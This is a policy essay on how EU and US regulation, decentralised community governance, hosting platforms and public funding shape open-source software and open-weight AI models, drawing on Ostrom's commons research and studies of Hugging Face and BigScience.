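The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, regulates the security of almost all software and connected devices sold in the EU. The draft exempted open-source software only outside "commercial activity". It defined that term broadly, which worried projects that charged for support or had paid developers. In April 2023, the OSI, the Eclipse Foundation and other organisations published an open letter asking the Commission to consult the open-source community.

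Debian's developers passed a general resolution on the draft in December 2023. They objected that Debian could not tell which of its software was commercial, because it doesn't track who employs or pays the authors. They also warned that a duty to report exploited flaws to the authorities within 24 hours would disrupt coordinated disclosure. But the EU's negotiators had already reached a political agreement on 30 November, so the vote came too late to influence its main terms. The foundations, which employ people to follow legislation, had made their case months earlier.

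The final law has a separate category for such foundations, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to developing particular open-source programs intended for commercial use and ensures they remain viable.

| Who | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer, such as a company that sells a router | Secure the product, repair flaws throughout its support period and report exploited ones | Up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
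| A steward, such as a foundation | Keep a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in programs it helps develop | None |
| A volunteer who contributes to a project for which someone else is responsible | None | None |

The law entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties, including the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027. Lobbying worked, at least for volunteers and foundations. But the steward category fits some communities badly. A steward must be a legal entity, and Debian is not one. If Software in the Public Interest counted as Debian's steward, it would need a security policy for developers it has no authority to instruct.

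The law also imposes a duty of reciprocity that does not depend on copyright. A manufacturer that finds a security flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. This applies even to components under permissive licences, which do not require users to share their changes. But the duty covers only security fixes, and it will bring more reports to maintainers who already have too many.

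### Open models in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act eases some duties for open-source AI. It exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, which cover areas including chatbots and deepfakes. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. Developers who release these models as open source need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on their models. They must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

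To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Unlike the OSAID, the Act does not require developers to publish the training code. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models that developers charge for and licences that allow only research or limit the number of users.

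The relief for general-purpose models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of text fragments in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 builds on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, before the additional training that produced R1.

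The automatic test for systemic risk depends on computing power, which is a poor measure of what a model can do. As developers train more efficiently, more capable models can fall below the threshold and keep the exemption, unless the Commission designates them as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce its risks whether or not the weights are public.

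### American measures

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no exemption for open-weight models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a large developer that does this must publish a safety framework and a report on the model, but it does not need the state's permission. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Volunteers and small nonprofits are far below these limits, so they are exempt because of their size, whatever licence they use.

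Federal policy treats open models separately, mostly through advice and voluntary arrangements. In 2024 the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict the models for now, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. The White House's voluntary cyber reviews reportedly leave out open models, so developers of these models face the fewest federal checks.

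### Whether communities or lawmakers move first

Communities still act before copyright law is clear, as they did in the 1980s. Asahi, for example, changed its licence without any court ruling on AI rewrites. Courts take years to answer narrow questions, and by then programmers may use the tools in question differently.

Lawmakers now act before open-source communities do, a reversal of the earlier order. The European Commission published its cybersecurity proposal seven months before the foundations' open letter and 15 months before Debian's resolution. The AI Act, which has its own test for open-source models, entered into force in August 2024, two months before the OSI approved its definition. Communities now have to respond on a legislature's timetable, which favours organisations with paid staff over those that need a vote of volunteers.

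Regulation may also support copyleft where copyright has become weaker. A company that uses AI to rewrite a copyleft library for a product it sells in the EU becomes responsible for the security of the rewrite, normally for at least five years. That raises *U*, the cost of maintaining a rewrite alone, and gives some companies a reason to keep using the shared library and accept its license conditions.

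## Decentralised decision: who can change a norm when nobody is in charge

When legislatures set the timetable, someone has to answer on behalf of open-source communities, and many have nobody with the authority to do so. The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that communities without a central authority cannot speed up enough to match AI. But many open-source projects do have someone with authority over some decisions. Debian elects a leader, Torvalds has the final say on the Linux kernel, and Meta alone decides what it releases as Llama.

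How decentralised an arrangement is depends on who may decide a rule, whom the rule binds, and who can leave by forking. It is most decentralised when many people share the decision, the rule binds few others, and leaving is easy.

| Arrangement | Who may decide | Whom the decision binds | Who can leave by forking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project, such as Debian | Its developers and the people they elect | People who contribute to it | Anyone who can recruit enough volunteers |
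| Foundation, such as the Linux Foundation | Its board and staff, within what each project has agreed | The projects it hosts | A project's developers, though the foundation may keep the name |
| Company-run model release, such as Llama | The company | People who accept its licence | Anyone can alter the weights, but few can train a successor |
| Hosting platform, such as Hugging Face | The company that runs it | Everyone who uses the site | Anyone can move their files, but not their audience |

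The threat of a fork makes leaders of software projects compromise, but it is much weaker against a company that trains models. People who leave Debian can take everything they need to build the next version, while people who stop relying on Meta can keep the Llama weights but not the training data or the computers.

### Where one success or one failure is enough

Decentralisation can slow a response because no body can bind everyone. The Open Source Initiative, for example, can define open-source AI but can't make companies use the term that way. Volunteers lack the money and computing power to build an alternative when they dislike what a company does. One dissenter can also release the kind of model that everyone else withholds.

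If eight developers each have a 90 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, as supposed earlier, the chance that at least one publishes it is 57 percent. Even if none of them is reckless and all estimate the danger honestly, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to publish. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

The same arithmetic can also work in a community's favour. Suppose *n* projects are looking for a rule that keeps out careless AI-written patches, and each independently has a chance *q* of finding one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is

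1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each of 20 projects has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent, and the others can copy the result. Decentralisation helps in cases like this, where one success is enough for everyone, but it hurts when a single project's failure would harm them all.

Between May and October 2026, the Linux kernel, GNOME and curl each changed how they handle security reports, and each chose a different rule. A central authority would have had to choose one rule for all three, probably before anyone knew which worked. Projects have also copied one another, as OpenInfra did with Apache's label for AI-written code.

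The calculation overstates the chance of success, though. If 20 projects use only four different texts, there are four trials, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34 percent. Projects also need to know which rule worked before they can sensibly copy it, and few have measured the effects of their own rules.

Experiments must also use few shared resources. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how European groups used public computing grants to train separate models for French, Finnish, Italian and other languages. Several of the models worked well in their languages, but the groups had divided the computing time so finely that none could train a model near the frontier. A project can try a new contribution rule without using up anyone else's resources, but these groups were all drawing on the same limited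 supply.

The fifth premise is therefore too general. Communities without a central authority can respond quickly when each project can protect itself, as with careless patches. They have much more trouble when preventing a harm requires everyone to hold back, or when only people with a great deal of computing power can address it.

### Ostrom's conditions for governing a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a similar problem in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Each fisher gains from an extra catch while everyone shares the loss, so many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom found that some users had governed these resources successfully for centuries. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (eds. Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalls comparing lasting systems with failed ones to find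 the specific rules behind success. After weeks without finding any, she looked for more general regularities and arrived at eight conditions.

Her conditions concern resources that people can use up. Copying a model's weights leaves just as much for everyone else, but contributors can use up reviewers' time, so that time fits her theory better. The table applies her conditions to both.

| Ostrom's condition | Reviewers' time in a volunteer project | An open model after its release |
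|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Largely met, because a project can limit who submits | Not met, because anyone may hold a copy |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Often not met, because large users need not help | Often not met, for the same reason |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Met for members, less so for newcomers | Rarely met, because the developer writes the terms |
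| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Met, because submissions are usually public | Not met when people run the model privately |
| Graduated sanctions | Met for regular contributors | Barely met |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Met in some projects | Rarely met outside the hosting platform |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | Largely met | Largely met for developers |
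| Small groups nested in larger ones | Met in large projects such as Debian | Rarely met |

Boundaries matter because people who limit their own use want to know that strangers won't take what they leave. But people also need to know that a boundary exists. Ostrom gives the example of the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. Maps and tourist brochures clearly marked its limits, but almost 80 percent of the farmers surveyed in a community in one of its buffer zones knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Restrictions on how models may be used have the same weakness, since they seldom reach the people who use applications built on those models.

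Monitoring works best when the monitors are users or answer to them. Ostrom cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which found that local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to watch what others took, and that forests were in better condition where they did. People may also guard a forest more carefully because it is in good condition. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work also reports that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders. Any member of a software project can read a suspicious patch, but nobody can see what a stranger does with a model on a home computer.

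Ostrom found that many lasting systems used graduated sanctions, in which the first penalty was tiny. This surprised her because research on policing held that a penalty should outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. She thinks the small penalty works mainly as information, because offenders learn that someone noticed and everyone else sees that the rule still holds. A maintainer can do the same by commenting on a careless patch, closing the next one and banning the contributor after a third.

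Penalties that start with a mild warning and increase with each offence fail when a banned person can return under a new name, as some of curl's reporters did, because every offence then looks like the first. They also suit only harms that a community can survive once, since a warning comes too late after someone has published a dangerous model.

The evidence for the conditions is fairly good in the settings where Ostrom developed them. Michael Cox classified 33 papers that had tested them. Of these, 24 supported the conditions moderately or strongly, and only one strongly contradicted them. But the papers were about natural resources such as forests, pastures and fisheries, so they are only a guide to what to look for in software.

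Ostrom's work also helps explain why some groups change their rules slowly. Where outside authorities did not recognise a group's right to organise, it had to rely almost entirely on unanimity, because anyone who lost a vote could ask the authorities to intervene. This made rules hard to change. Boehm similarly attributes the stalled debates at KDE to a lack of written procedures. Both accounts suggest that a group without a boss can move quickly if it has an accepted way to outvote a minority.

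### Who decides in open model projects

Large open models rarely come from groups with nobody in charge. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face whose parent models had been adapted more than 100 times, then added projects known for working openly. They sorted the projects into five types: company-led, led by one research institute, led by several institutes, grassroots with a nonprofit sponsor, and grassroots with a company sponsor.

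Even the grassroots projects had central leadership. BigScience, which built BLOOM, brought together more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations and divided them into working groups. But Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working on it full time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. A developer from EleutherAI still found the project slow and told researchers that committees are "very inefficient ways to reach consensus".

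EleutherAI's core team makes decisions about its two most popular software libraries, because a careless change could break the work of thousands of users. Volunteers can start other projects on its Discord server and organise them as they like. This resembles the division the arithmetic suggests, in which people experiment freely where mistakes do little harm and a central group keeps control where one mistake affects everyone.

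A centrally run project could adopt a safety rule quickly, but Linåker and colleagues found responsible AI practices and safety "largely absent" from what developers told them, apart from concerns about copyright and data licences. This is weak evidence that developers neglect safety, because the researchers asked about collaboration, motives and governance. Their sample also favours successful, well-known projects, and they did not separately interview users or outside contributors.

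Users have little influence over most models. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5 percent had any comments or pull requests. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

The researchers also measured whether activity rose or fell over time, using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of weeks and subtracts the share of pairs in which activity fell from the share in which it rose. It runs from −1 for constant decline to 1 for constant growth. For models with more than 100 participants, tau was consistently below −0.3, which means that, ignoring ties, activity was lower in the later week in at least 65 percent of pairs. Popular models lost their communities faster than obscure ones did, whereas popular software projects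 usually last longer than obscure ones.

Users had mostly moved to newer models. Total comments on the site were almost nine times as high in the last three months of the data as in the first three. Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking gives dissenters little leverage over a model's developer, because users move to the next model before dissenters can organise a fork. They compare the pattern to a software community going through a hostile fork every 50 days.

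Users who switch to another model also put some pressure on developers, since a company with an unpopular licence can lose its users within weeks. But users can only choose among models that somebody has paid to train. They can't work together to fix a model's faults, because outsiders can do little to a finished model beyond improving its documentation or making their own variant. Geneformer, a model for studying genes, is one exception. Outsiders made substantial technical contributions to it, and its maintainer answered their requests for code and data. The study also misses communities that meet elsewhere, such as EleutherAI's.

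Companies have a large say even in projects that look independent of them. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) combines four studies, including one of 43 AI programs that companies donated to the Linux Foundation and one of collaboration between rival companies on three major AI libraries. Osborne concludes that open-source AI works largely as a "commons of capital", in which companies both cooperate and compete. Donating a program to a foundation opens up its governance, but companies also donate to attract developers and shape industry standards. Osborne worked part-time for the Linux Foundation while writing the paper, which makes his criticism more credible. The donations do not necessarily harm users, who may benefit from the same standards.

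### What hosting platforms can remove or restrict

A hosting platform can act faster than any of these projects because it needs nobody's consent. It can delete files, suspend an account, or let a developer require approval before anyone downloads a model. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, after its creator had let it post thousands of messages there. People who already had the model could keep it.

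GitHub disabled the xz repository in March 2024, soon after Freund described the backdoor. That stopped people from downloading the bad releases there, but it also temporarily kept investigators from reading the project's history on the site. A platform that acts within hours will sometimes make such mistakes and needs a quick way to reverse them.

People also get around restrictions. To download Llama 3 from Hugging Face, users had to accept Meta's terms and hand over contact details. Choksi and colleagues found a discussion with 53 replies about refused requests, and in other comments users directed each other to copies that people had uploaded elsewhere. An unlicensed model leaked from the French company Mistral had some of the most sustained discussion in the dataset. Hugging Face could have removed such copies, so what it tolerates matters as much as its written rules.

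The power to remove a model stays with the hosting platform even when thousands of people develop models, because they publish and look for them in the same place. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99 percent of downloads, so removing one popular model can affect more people than a decision by hundreds of small projects. Removal mostly stops casual users, though, because determined users can find the files on another site.

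Platforms can also help communities govern themselves. When GitHub let maintainers restrict pull requests in 2026, every project on the site could use the new settings without building anything. But GitHub's users don't elect the people who decide which settings exist, so GitHub fails Ostrom's condition that most people affected by the rules can help change them. If GitHub published its reasons for removals and offered a fast appeal, it would at least meet her condition about settling disputes.

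### Public funding and its critics

Tan and colleagues think open-source AI will not give the public dependable access to AI unless governments help pay for it. Downloaded weights are useless to someone who can't afford to run them, and the companies that train the strongest open models can stop releasing them whenever they like. They cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's Llama models and that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026.

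Their alternative, which they call public AI, has four parts:

1. Governments fund the whole life of a model, including the computing power to run it.
2. Researchers and communities outside the large companies can build, adapt and use competitive models.
3. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities and national laboratories, host the models.
4. Companies make commitments about openness, safety and community control, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

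Parts of the proposal already exist. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses donated computing power from several countries to run models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free. Tan works for the Public AI Network, so he has a stake in the proposal.

One objection is that the market already supplies cheap AI, including open models run by commercial hosts. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can withdraw a service or change its terms. This is a good reason to worry about future models, but a weaker reason to worry about weights that people already hold under an irrevocable licence.

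The paper disputes others' view that open source will catch up without public money. It cites monthly downloads from January 2026 of 6 million for one of Meta's Llama models, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for a recent OLMo. Downloads measure popularity more than quality, however. The nonprofit LAION, which used public supercomputers, had 14 million monthly downloads for a model that links sound and language. This shows that public support can produce a widely used model, but it may be weak evidence about frontier language models, which cost much more. One of the paper's authors belongs to LAION.

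Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential, but they point out that it can't create access to a model nobody has built. This is their reply to critics who would rather regulate companies than build public alternatives. Public funding has limits too, because a funder can demand outside audits of the models it pays for but can't stop a company from publishing a different one.

The most serious objection is that governments are slow and that special interests can capture public projects. Tan and colleagues call the concern valid but cite successes such as GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, is a less encouraging example that is closer to AI. It recently received more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, but its early models are, by the paper's own account, unremarkable beside the leading open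 ones.

The other case is scikit-learn, a machine-learning library run by a community of maintainers. Osborne followed it for 17 months and conducted 25 interviews with maintainers, sponsors and French officials. France announced a €32 million grant in November 2021, and by the last interview none of the money had arrived. In that time, open models could have matched the closed models available at the start and then fallen behind newer ones. Officials also wanted the library to expand into deep learning as a "sovereign" alternative to American software. The maintainers refused because it was outside their expertise, and the officials gave way.

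### Foundations compared with public institutions

A foundation can usually move faster than a government. The Linux Foundation announced Valkey eight days after Redis changed its licence. A foundation also gives rival companies a neutral place to share work. But its money comes largely from companies, and that money may not reach the people who do the work. Osborne cites a 2020 survey of 369 open-source developers in which only 12 percent found funding through a foundation or similar body very or extremely useful.

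Public institutions can pay for computing power that few foundations could afford, and voters can hold them to account, at least indirectly. They can also support work with no commercial use, such as models for languages with few speakers. But their priorities can change with an election, and a national government may favour its own companies over users elsewhere.

Scikit-learn's maintainers accept money from companies and the French government, and keep control through written rules. Companies can pay between €30,000 and €100,000 a year to join a consortium that advises on the project's plans, but the consortium's technical committee can't override the maintainers when they broadly agree. When one sponsor asked for links to its own tools in the documentation, the maintainers refused because they considered it free advertising. One maintainer also welcomed the French grant's requirement to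 find matching funds elsewhere in the EU, because they thought it would be dangerous to rely only on companies or only on the French government.

A project that trains large models could adopt the same rules, but they would protect it less. Scikit-learn's maintainers can keep working on ordinary computers if a sponsor leaves. A group training a model has to stop if its only supplier of computing power withdraws, whoever has the right to decide under its constitution. To avoid this, it would need several suppliers or a contract that guarantees computing time until training ends.
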